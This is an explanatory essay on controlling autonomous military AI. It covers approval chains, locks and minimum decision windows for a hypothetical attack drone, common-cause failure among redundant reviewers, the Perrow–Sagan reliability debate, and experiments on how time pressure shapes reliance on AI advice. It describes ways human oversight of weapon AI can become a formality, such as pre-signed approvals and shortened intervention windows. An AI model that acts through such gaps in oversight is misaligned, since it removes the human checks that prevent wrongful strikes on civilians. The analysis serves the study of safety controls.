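# Added Steps and Longer Decision Times as Controls on Autonomous Military AI

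## What does it mean to put steps and time between having a military AI and using it?

Armed forces have software that recognises targets, ranks them and steers weapons towards them, and some weapons can attack without a further human command. A force that has such a capability can add steps and time before letting it act. It can require approvals from separate bodies, install technical barriers, or set a minimum time for people to decide. Companies that run power grids and factories face a similar choice with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Whether these measures make anyone safer depends on what each added step does.

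Possession means having a capability, deployment means placing it with a unit or in a live system, and use means letting it act on the world. The degrees of separation are the number of independently controlled steps between possession and use. The steps must be independent because otherwise one fault can defeat several supposedly separate checks at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, if three officers approve a strike based on the same computer-labelled image, a wrong label gets past all three.

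### One drone, from purchase to strike

Suppose an army buys a small attack drone. Its camera feeds recognition software that marks vehicles on an operator's screen. The software runs on an edge device, a computer on or near the weapon, so cutting any link to a data centre does not switch the software off.

When the army buys the drone, it can choose whether to include a mode in which the software picks targets by itself, and its lawyers can review the design before anyone signs the contract. This stage never fully ends, because the software keeps changing after delivery. Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 require a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

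Testing comes next. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Tests in a forest would not expose this fault. If a rule cleared drones only for terrain where they had been tested, a drone using this model could not be sent to a desert until testers had tried it there.

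The army then fields the drone. In the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), "fielding" means placing a weapon in operational use or making it available for such use, which matches deployment. This stage can require a good deal of paperwork. In autumn 2026 the Pentagon named four barriers that had delayed its own counter-drone systems: permission to operate on its networks, radio frequencies, weapons-safety reviews and legal reviews. In the announcement, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the Pentagon tells approvers to treat delay as an operational risk and to finish most legal reviews within about ten days. The Pentagon listed these barriers in order to reduce them, but they are also a fair list of the steps between having a weapon and using it.

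Activation happens on the day of the mission, when a commander assigns an area and a time limit and the crew arms and launches the drone. Over the area, the software marks a truck as a missile launcher. Either the operator approves an attack on it or the drone attacks without approval. Someone may still be able to call off the attack until impact if the radio link holds.

UN delegates have described much the same chain. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has met to discuss rules for such weapons. According to the group's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), delegations placed human control in research and development, in testing and review, in deployment and command, and in use and abort. Some added the decision to procure at the start and an assessment of use at the end. The later stages are easy to neglect. The US Government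 Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### Approvals, locks and clocks

Some controls along this chain are organisational and require someone else to agree. Others are technical and require someone to unlock, connect or install something before the weapon can act. Temporal controls require a set time to pass. According to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS*, Marcel Dickow drew part of this distinction at a UN meeting when he separated "control by design", the technical features that let a person control the machine, from "control in use", the procedures for doing so.

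These kinds of control often overlap. De-alerting, for example, means changing the state of nuclear forces, perhaps mechanically, so that launching them takes longer.

Here is where each kind could sit for the imagined drone. No army would be likely to adopt every entry.

| Stage | Someone else agrees | Someone unlocks, connects or installs | A set time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Buyers and lawyers | Self-targeting mode, absent from the delivered software | Trial period before the full order |
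| Testing | Test body outside the programme | Live warhead, held back until tests end | Minimum trial in each terrain |
| Fielding | Safety and network authorities | Frequencies and network access | Fixed review period |
| Activation | Commander outside the drone unit | Arming key, mission file with area limits | Gap between tasking and launch |
| Target selection | Operator, perhaps a second officer | Command without which the warhead stays safe | Minimum viewing time per target |
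| Strike | Officer with power to abort | Working link, or disarming if the link fails | Circling time before the final dive |

The difference between a written rule and a lock shows up when something breaks. Suppose the army orders that an operator must approve every target, and an enemy then jams the radio. The operator can no longer approve anything, so what the drone does depends on how engineers built it. The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive, since replaced, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and engage targets that an operator had not already chosen.

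### Weapons that select and software that recommends

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition follows the Department of Defense's and does not come from a treaty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) similarly describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, but the group agreed to that description only provisionally. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and did not decide whether it will be binding.

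It matters whether a person or the software "selects" the target. A person has selected it if an officer picks out one column of tanks and the weapon homes in on that column, but the software selects if the officer orders attacks on any tank in the valley. In 2026, the chair of the UN expert group made the same distinction between a group of targets that the attackers have themselves determined and a class within which the system determines what to hit. The distinction is harder to apply when targets move. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the original human choice still covers a lone tank that may have belonged to the group.

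A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends options, such as targets, for people to approve, and does not fire weapons itself. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on hand-built decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from data. The recognition software would be decision support if it sat in a headquarters and produced a list of suspected launchers for a pilot to bomb. The paper's main point is that objections to one type of system do not automatically apply to the other.

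A system with a human in the loop needs a person to approve each action, while a system with a human on the loop acts without approval under the supervision of a person who can stop it. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off, the second system can therefore carry out a strike that the first would not.

The same drone may be able to operate with or without a person approving each target. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can execute a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the person in the loop. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that an attack drone may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed modes as the mission changes. If that shift takes only a change of setting, there is less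 separation between having the AI and using it than the army's rules suggest.

Requiring human approval for each attack would prevent a weapon from engaging on its own, but it would give up the speed gained by removing slower human thought from that stage, according to the Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway*. US planners expect to want that speed. Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 anticipates a shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine also cautions against relying too heavily on AI output.

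### Harmful reliance

People rely on machines all the time, mostly to their benefit. Harmful reliance means acting on a machine's output, or letting the machine act, when an adequate check would have stopped the action.

In the truck example, the software labels a farmer's truck a missile launcher and the operator approves the strike. If a second camera angle was available and would have shown bales of hay, this was harmful reliance. If the target was instead an enemy decoy that no available check could have exposed, the strike was still a mistake, but another check of the same sort would not have helped. If the operator approved without looking and the truck really was a launcher, nothing went wrong this time, but the operator still has the habit of approving without checking.

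One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. Wood and colleagues list it among the common objections to decision support, though how strong it is under time pressure is an empirical question. In other cases, an operator may doubt the label but have no second source to consult, no time to consult it, or no authority to refuse. Extra seconds help an operator who lacks time, but they help much less when the operator has only the software's own picture to look at.

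### The time budget

The decision window is the time a person has to judge and act after the information arrives and before acting becomes too late or happens automatically. It is what remains after everything else has taken its share:

W = T − (d + p + c + e)

T is the time from when a threat could first be detected until a response must have taken effect. Sensors take d to detect the threat, software takes p to process the data, messages take c to travel to the person and back, and the response takes e to execute.

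In an illustrative case, radar could first pick up an incoming missile 60 seconds before impact. Detection takes 10 seconds, processing 10, and communication 5, and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to launch and reach the missile. These steps total 45 seconds, which leaves a person about 15. Some of that time goes to reading the screen, so the person has even less time to question what it shows.

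Small changes can greatly affect the time available for a decision. If the radar picks up the missile ten seconds late, the window falls from 15 seconds to 5. If a rule requires a second approver at another headquarters, and reaching that officer takes 8 seconds, the two people share the remaining 7. Four missiles at once leave one operator under 4 seconds for each. Cutting software processing from 10 seconds to 2 lengthens the window to 23 seconds. But a commander can use those 8 seconds to fire sooner or handle more targets, in which case the operator gets no extra time to decide.

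When the person is on the loop, the designers can shorten the time available to intervene. If they set the system to fire six seconds after the alert, the supervisor has at most six seconds to stop it, even though the missile's flight would have allowed fifteen. Some defences need that kind of speed. Delegations to the GGE on LAWS discussed an existing system against rockets, artillery and mortars that relies on automation to act fast enough, while operators supervise it and can intervene.

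The case of the drone and the truck is different because a truck parked at a depot may stay there for hours, so taking a minute for a second look does little harm. A short decision window in this case comes from the tempo commanders have chosen or from fear that the truck will drive off, and commanders can reconsider both.

### Choices that come before the approval

The operator's approval is often not the moment of decision. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof's post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a routine F-16 bombing mission. Ekelhof's wider research drew on conversations with more than 50 practitioners. Air forces divide such a mission into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. The target is a military compound, the night is cloudy with heavy rain, and the bombs steer by GPS. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and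 a commander vet the target before take-off. The pilot flies to within range, the bomb's computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot probably never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal analysis.

One can argue that this pilot exercises no real control, or that the pilot does, by knowingly releasing a known weapon at a known target. Ekelhof thinks it is a mistake to focus on the pilot, since many people exercise control at many points in the process. This is a serious argument for adding steps early, because planned targeting gives people time to analyse a target in detail, which nobody can do in a 15-second window.

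Adding steps and time before use also has a limit. Under what diplomats call the Dutch or "wider loop" approach, commanders exercise the required human control when they plan the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) count this among the overly permissive views. The example of the scattered tank formation suggests why, since even a careful choice can be out of date twenty minutes later.

AI complicates this because it can enter at those early points. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) treats a decision as the output of a process and compares it to a recipe, in which swapping one spice for another changes the dish. US Army planners, for instance, set "decision points" in advance, which are moments when a commander expects to choose among listed courses of action. If software helps write the list or determine that the moment has come, it has shaped the choice before the commander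 makes it. Similarly, recognition software that passes over a hundred vehicles and shows the operator one has already done most of the selecting.

An approval at the end of such a process may be a real check or a formality, and the log looks the same either way. Each step should therefore be judged by whether it can change the outcome or only records that a person was present. For the drone operator, that depends on what they would have seen if the truck belonged to a farmer, which source it would have come from, how many seconds they would have had left, and what power they had to say no.

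## When does an extra step lower the risk, and when does it only appear to?

The case for adding checks rests on multiplying their miss rates. Suppose three officers review every strike that targeting software proposes, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the wrong strikes, or about one in 1,000.

Now suppose that a fifth of each officer's misses come from a cause that all three share, such as a wrong label on the image they are all looking at. Those misses let 2% of wrong strikes past everyone at once. The officers miss the other 8% separately, and the chance that all three do so is 0.08³, or about 0.05%. Added together:

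0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205

About 2% of wrong strikes now get through, some twenty times as many, although each officer is exactly as good as before.

Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, trace such common-cause failures to a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which is whatever exposes all the components to that cause. In the example, the software's mistake is the cause and the shared image is the coupling mechanism. The calculation above is a simple form of the beta-factor model, in which beta is the share of a component's failures in which all the components fail together.

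Separate machine parts can also fail together from a single cause. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had made the same mistake on each, fitting new oil plugs without their O-rings. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants still treat such common-cause failures as important contributors to risk.

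The table extends the example to cover one to four officers. Its last column assumes that each officer also wrongly refuses 5% of needed strikes, and that one refusal stops a strike.

| Officers | Wrong strikes let through, independent misses | Wrong strikes let through, a fifth of misses shared | Needed strikes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 14.3% |
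| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% | 18.5% |

When officers share some of their misses, adding a second officer helps a great deal, but adding a fourth does almost nothing. Halving the shared portion, from a fifth of misses to a tenth, would cut the rate at which all three officers miss the same error to about 1.1%. An army considering a fourth officer would therefore probably do better to give one of the existing three a separate source of information.

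The one-fifth figure is only an assumption. Officers who see only the software's picture might miss nearly all the same wrong strikes, in which case three officers would let through almost as many as one.

Adding more software may not help either. Dulac and colleagues point out that redundancy protects against random failures, but most software-related accidents come from a misunderstanding of what the software was supposed to do. A recognition model that was trained on forest scenes and mistakes desert trucks for launchers will tend to repeat the mistake, and so will a second copy.

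### Needed actions that the checks block

If three officers must all approve a strike, and each independently makes the mistake of refusing 5% of needed strikes, together they block 1 − 0.95³ of them, or about 14%. If a fifth of each officer's wrongful refusals had a cause shared by all three, they would still block about 12%. So when errors share causes, an army can lose most of the protection it expected from three reviewers and still have nearly as many needed strikes blocked.

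Nuclear planners have faced a version of this problem for decades. The political scientist Peter Feaver named it the "always/never" dilemma: weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told a US Senate committee that measures to improve one of these can compromise the other. If leaders give lower-ranking commanders authority in advance, an enemy is less likely to disable the force with a first strike, but a confused or disobedient commander is more likely to use a weapon. Codes and locks reduce that danger but can leave a force unable to respond, which Feaver calls failing "impotent" rather than just failing safe. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* extends the problem to computer networks, where defenders may need authority in advance because they have to act quickly.

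The right balance depends partly on how many proposals are wrong. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 strikes and 50 are wrong. One officer lets 5 of the wrong ones through and blocks about 48 of the 950 needed ones. If three officers must all approve each strike, and all three miss a fifth of the wrong strikes that one officer would miss, they let 1 through and block about 135 needed ones. The two extra officers prevent four more wrong strikes but also block nearly 90 more needed ones. That trade would be easy to accept for nuclear launches but terrible for interceptors fired at incoming missiles.

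An army can also let a strike proceed with two approvals out of three. Independent officers would then block only 0.7% of needed strikes but let through 2.8% of wrong ones. However, a single officer who has noticed the bales of hay on the farmer's truck could no longer stop the attack.

People also adapt to controls that get in their way. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the stronger the subordinates' incentive to find workarounds, which the commanders may not know about or fully understand. A drone unit that keeps losing targets while it waits for a second approver might persuade that officer to sign a batch of approvals in advance each morning, and the records would still list two approvals per strike.

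### Slack and the chance to recover

A check is more useful if there is still time to act on what it finds. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied this problem after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes his definition of a tightly coupled system as one with "no slack or buffer or give" between its parts. The steps in such a system run in a fixed order, nobody can delay them, and there is only one way to reach the goal. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order or try something else.

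Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* pairs coupling with a second property, interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand a failure even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff can delay or retract a bad decision. Perrow is concerned with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and he counts weapon systems among them. In such systems, small failures can combine and spread before anyone understands them. He calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

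At Three Mile Island, four failures interacted, though operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half the core melted. Perrow writes that all of it could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident. That insight could help only because the accident was slow enough that the whole core had not already melted.

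Engineers and managers can build slack into a system. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once rules kept aircraft apart and confined them to narrow routes. That separation gives controllers time to correct a mistake before two aircraft meet. A pause between the software's label and the weapon's release would give the attack drone similar slack, because a wrong label would stay on a screen long enough that someone might question it.

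Slack is expensive and slows the system, so designers often remove it. Perrow also saw a difficulty in deciding who should have control. Fast, fixed processes are better controlled centrally, since only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, but unexpected combinations of small failures are better handled by the people closest to them. Sending each strike to a distant headquarters for approval adds a degree of separation, but it may also give the decision to someone who knows less about what is unusual on the ground.

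### How safeguards can backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, who had studied accidents and near misses in US nuclear forces, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. Sagan acknowledged in the abstract, reproduced in Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe*, that even unreliable components can quickly make a system more reliable if they are independent and work in parallel. But he argued that added parts often affect each other.

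An added safeguard can raise risk most directly through hidden interactions with the rest of the system. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* retells Sagan's example of aircraft engines. Extra engines make it less likely that a plane will have no working engine, but more likely that at least one will catch fire and bring the plane down. Extra guards similarly raise the chance that one is working for the attackers. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

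People may also relax when they know that someone else is checking. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, discusses two American F-15 pilots who shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq. Both pilots were supposed to identify the helicopters independently. The second could not get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters, so the required second identification never took place. Each pilot nevertheless assumed that the other had identified the helicopters correctly.

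Sagan's remaining mechanism is greater risk-taking. Managers who feel safer may run more dangerous operations, which uses up the margin the safeguard gave them. Dulac and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which managers decided to launch in cold weather partly because the booster joint had a backup O-ring. The primary ring failed, and this led the backup to fail too. A commander might likewise accept strikes closer to a village because three officers will review each one.

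Sagan's argument establishes that these effects are possible, but *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) shows that his figures depend heavily on assumptions. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. The force's effectiveness peaks at about 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The force then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there for every larger force on Bunn's chart. Nobody had public data to determine which version was right. Bunn found the multiplying version more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces and presumably would not if each guard's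 effectiveness fell to nothing.

Bunn also noted that a larger force can do things a small one cannot, such as keeping two people present wherever a single traitor could cause a catastrophe. He thought numbers alone could also affect morale, because guards who expect to lose may run away, and reinforcements could give them a reason to stay.

Ghaffarzadegan put Sagan's mechanisms into a computer simulation in which managers keep hiring guards until security seems adequate. Infiltration made security rise and then fall. Shirking wasted guards and worsened the damage from infiltration, but did not cause a reversal by itself. Neither did greater risk-taking, though it kept using up the spare security until the site was vulnerable. The reversal disappeared when managers increased their capacity to supervise guards along with the number of guards. The simulation uses invented values, so it cannot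 be used to estimate how often real safeguards backfire, but it suggests that shared failures such as infiltration deserve more attention than shirking.

### The reply from aircraft carriers

Another group of researchers had been studying organisations that seemed to have fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would predict. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examined flight operations on US aircraft carriers, and the group also studied air traffic control and an electricity company. These researchers became known as high-reliability theorists, and they attribute reliability to training, learning from near misses, and a commitment to safety at every level. Sagan did not regard them as naive, and wrote that their theory does not assume perfectly rational people (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

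Their work offers an answer to the F-15 case. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches a landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversees them. Crew members learn that whoever notices a problem is responsible for it until they solve it or someone better placed takes over. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. If an organisation trains people this way, a second checker need not make the first one careless.

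I would trust this reply more if the carriers had been a harder test. Dulac and colleagues argue that the organisations in these studies were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. The researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft, and those crews understood their equipment almost completely.

Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, writes that the project's researchers deliberately picked organisations with good records and never meant to test a large sample. Such cases can show that layered human checks sometimes work well, but not how often they would work elsewhere. A unit using new recognition software in combat has less slack than a peacetime carrier and knows its equipment less well.

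The two camps never settled whether they disagreed. Bourrier reports that La Porte saw the carrier research as a follow-up to Perrow's work, but that Perrow rejected that description and suspected that the researchers had grown too close to the crews.

### What a useful step needs

Both sides' evidence points to conditions that an army could test before it relies on an added step.

The reviewer needs independent information. For the drone, that could be a second camera angle, a radar track or a report from someone on the ground, provided it has not passed through the same recognition software. Testers can measure independence by planting known errors in an exercise. If two reviewers each miss 10% of the errors and their misses are independent, both should miss the same error about 1% of the time. If both miss the same error 2.6% of the time, a shared cause accounts for about a fifth of each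 reviewer's misses. If that happens 9% of the time, the second reviewer adds very little. The test needs a lot of planted errors. With 100, two independent reviewers would both miss about one error, and two with the one-fifth overlap would both miss two or three, a difference that could easily be luck. With 1,000, the counts would be about 10 and 26.

Bunn recommended exercises for much the same purpose, and US nuclear sites already stage mock attacks. He warned that guards know when they are being tested, so the tests may not reveal shirking. Planted errors should therefore be unannounced, and a later step should block any strike on the false target.

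A reviewer who spots an error also needs the authority to refuse. The carrier rule is a good model because it lets a junior sailor stop a landing but not order one. An army can track how often reviewers refuse, how often someone overrules them, and what happens to their careers afterwards. If reviewers approve every planted error, testers have to ask them whether they failed to notice or felt unable to object, because the count is the same either way.

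The decision window must be long enough for the operator to consult the independent source, which may take much longer than pressing a button. Suppose checking a second camera takes 40 seconds and the decision window is 15 seconds. The operator can still approve the strike, but the second camera cannot affect the decision. Testers should time the check on a busy day with several targets waiting, because an average from quiet days would understate how long it takes.

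Finally, the system needs a safe state if nobody answers a request for approval. Engineers can test this by cutting the radio link and watching what a drone does. For a drone above a parked truck, the safe response is to hold fire and then return or disarm. For a ship under missile attack, holding fire may mean losing the ship, while automatic fire could hit a friendly aircraft. When neither option is safe, a last-second approval cannot fix the problem, and commanders have to deal with it before they switch the system on, for example by keeping friendly aircraft out of the area.

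## How much does extra time improve human judgement of a machine's advice?

Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the resulting attack. She proposed this minimum decision window in ARI's 2026 *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. Unlike most calls for human control over weapons, her proposal includes a specific time, so it can be compared with experimental findings.

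The rule would cover lethal decisions about people, and about platforms such as ships and vehicles, unless they are time-critical. Commanders could waive it when a mission required, but they would have to notify Congress, according to ARI's longer paper on the proposal. Systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells would be exempt, because some must act faster than a person can. Five seconds is the minimum, so commanders could require more time where civilians are close by. The law would also make human approval the default, and anyone who wanted a fully autonomous attack would have to justify it. That part of the proposal could be worthwhile even if five seconds is the wrong minimum.

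Viteznik's figure of five seconds lies between two bounds. She takes the lower one from studies of drivers who resume control of automated cars. With less than about three seconds, she writes, people cannot form even a minimal picture of what is around them, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. The upper bound comes from research on combat identification, the task of telling friend from enemy, in which ten-second delays made people perform worse. She does not present five seconds as enough time for good judgement, and ARI's paper says operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

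### Do findings about drivers apply to targeting?

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people 1- to 20-second animated clips of motorway traffic. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked which were going faster or slower than their own.

The time people needed depended on what they were asked to judge. About 7 seconds was enough to get the number of cars right, and their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving after about 12. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. This matters because ARI relies on a model in which people first perceive objects, then understand them, then project where they are going. The last step requires judging speed, which took people the longest.

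The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, so the experiment did not test five seconds. The participants also made no driving decisions. Lu and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend a general lead time for handing control back to a driver, because the time needed depends so much on the traffic.

Other driving research has found longer times that vary widely between drivers. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimated that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness. In a simulator study they cite, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as they did when already driving. When nothing was urgent, drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to EE World's account of work by Eriksson and Stanton. A minimum time based on the average driver would be too short for slower ones.

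Judging a target probably takes even longer than judging traffic. A driver can look up and see the road directly, but an operator at a console may see only what the software has already processed. Drivers in the clips had to say where the cars were, whereas an operator has to decide what an object is, and an enemy may have disguised it. However, the operator may have been following the target for several minutes, while a driver who has been reading starts with no knowledge of the traffic.

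In Viteznik's hypothetical example, a naval officer's screen shows 94% confidence that an approaching boat is hostile. The officer has no time to ask whether an intercepted radio signal came from the boat in the satellite image, or whether the software's training data included that type of hull. Five extra seconds might let her think of those questions, but to answer them she would need another sensor or another person, and probably minutes.

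ARI's upper bound comes from an experiment on delayed information. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, had 24 people play a soldier in a simulated landscape, with a handheld map that showed friendly positions. When the map ran ten seconds behind events, the players shot more friendly soldiers but still hit more than 90% of enemies. Nobody had to wait before firing, so the result cannot show that a ten-second wait is too long.

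Bryant and Smith's experiment shows how a pause could go wrong. If the operator's display freezes during the pause, the force will act on old information, but if the display keeps updating, the wait may reveal something new. Bryant and Smith also found that players shot about as many friendly soldiers when warned that the map was ten seconds old as when they were not warned.

### What happens when people get more seconds

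Experiments on AI advice test this more directly. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained 47 online participants to predict whether students would pass a course, and told them that an AI doing the same task was 85% accurate. The researchers then planted errors by reversing eight of the AI's correct predictions. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and could not move on early.

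Participants rejected 48% of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues attribute the change to anchoring, the tendency to start from a suggested answer and adjust too little. Adjusting takes effort, so people with more time can move further from a wrong suggestion.

The estimated gain was about one percentage point per extra second, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 1.8 points. The experiment was small, with only two planted errors per participant at each time limit, or 94 judgements per limit. Nobody had less than ten seconds, so the result provides little evidence about a choice between zero and five seconds.

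Even a real gain can take hours of extra review and be offset by the loss of good proposals. In the earlier example, software proposes 1,000 strikes, 50 of them wrong. Reviewers who performed like these participants would stop 24 of the wrong strikes with 10 seconds for each proposal and about 33 with 25 seconds. Stopping those nine or so additional strikes would take just over four more hours. If the extra time also led reviewers to reject another 1% of the 950 good proposals, they would lose about as many good strikes as the additional wrong ones they stopped.

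The second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. One group worked without the AI, and four saw its advice under different time rules. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in all five groups.

When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, 25 seconds was not enough for people to fully overcome the effect of seeing its advice. People who never saw the advice got 61.8% of these cases right, while people who saw it and had the same 25 seconds got 37.5% right. When the researchers also told participants that the AI's confidence was low, the figure rose to 43.8%.

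Rastogi and colleagues had hoped to improve on equal time limits by giving people longer where the AI was unsure. If *p* is the share of low-confidence cases, the two time limits must fit the average time available per case:

p × (time for low-confidence cases) + (1 − p) × (time for high-confidence cases) = average time

Half the cases were low-confidence, so allowing 25 seconds for those and 10 for the rest gave an average of 17.5 seconds. The researchers proved that if more time helps only in low-confidence cases, the best policy is to give those cases as much time as possible.

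Giving operators less time when the software is more confident might appeal to an army short of reviewers, but it depends on confidence scores being low when the software is likely to be wrong. A recognition model trained in forests may mislabel a truck in a desert with high confidence, and the operator would then have the least time to catch one of the worst errors. In the experiment, participants who got longer for some cases without being told why also agreed less often with the AI's high-confidence advice, perhaps because they had come to distrust it.

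### What happens when people get fewer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through logical rules, with help from an AI that gave the best answer about 60% of the time. Some participants saw a countdown with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per case. The researchers defined overreliance as giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best.

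In the main experiment, with 316 people, overreliance rose from 41% to 59% under time pressure when the advice appeared together with the question. Average time per case fell from 76 seconds to 41. Accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%, compared with a fall from 66% to 51% among participants without AI help. So a hurried person may follow more bad advice and still do better with the AI than without it, as long as the advice is usually good.

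An earlier experiment, in which 159 people alternated between working with and without a timer, found no clear rise in overreliance with the timer. This may be because people who had worked under time pressure kept their faster habits after the timer was removed. If military operators behave the same way, crews who learned a process at high speed may decide just as fast when a commander adds five seconds to it, then wait out the remaining time. However, the participants were online volunteers in a single session, and no lives depended on their answers.

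*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a pathology experiment that measured how far 28 participants moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's, from 0 if they ignored it to 1 if they adopted it. The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. This rise may not have been harmful, because the measure counts movement towards good advice as well as bad.

Time spent is also a poor measure of care. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who had more to lose took longer over their decisions but deferred more to the AI when it was wrong, though the difference in deference was only a trend. Participants set their own pace, so uncertainty may have caused both the longer deliberation and the deference. Still, if an army logs 20 seconds of viewing time per target, it cannot assume that the operator spent them looking for a reason to refuse.

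### Using the pause

A forced wait can help if it interrupts someone who is about to agree too easily. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tracked each person's trust in the AI on a ten-point scale. Whenever trust rose above eight, the person had to wait ten seconds after seeing the recommendation before making a final decision. These pauses reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. This is the nearest experimental match to Viteznik's rule, but the wait was twice as long and applied only when trust was high. A fixed pause before every strike would be easier to write into law, but people might get used to it more easily.

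In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to make people think about an AI's advice: making them wait for the advice, having them answer before they saw it, and showing it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with an AI that only explained its recommendations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which suggests that real users might press to have them removed.

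Answering first also helped in the alien experiment. Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice overrelied on it 44% of the time, compared with 59% for those who saw the advice at once. They also took longer, at 55 seconds per case instead of 41. With an attack drone, the operator would equivalently see the raw camera image and say what it contains before the software's label appears. That is practical when the target is a parked truck, but 14 extra seconds would use up nearly all of a 15-second window.

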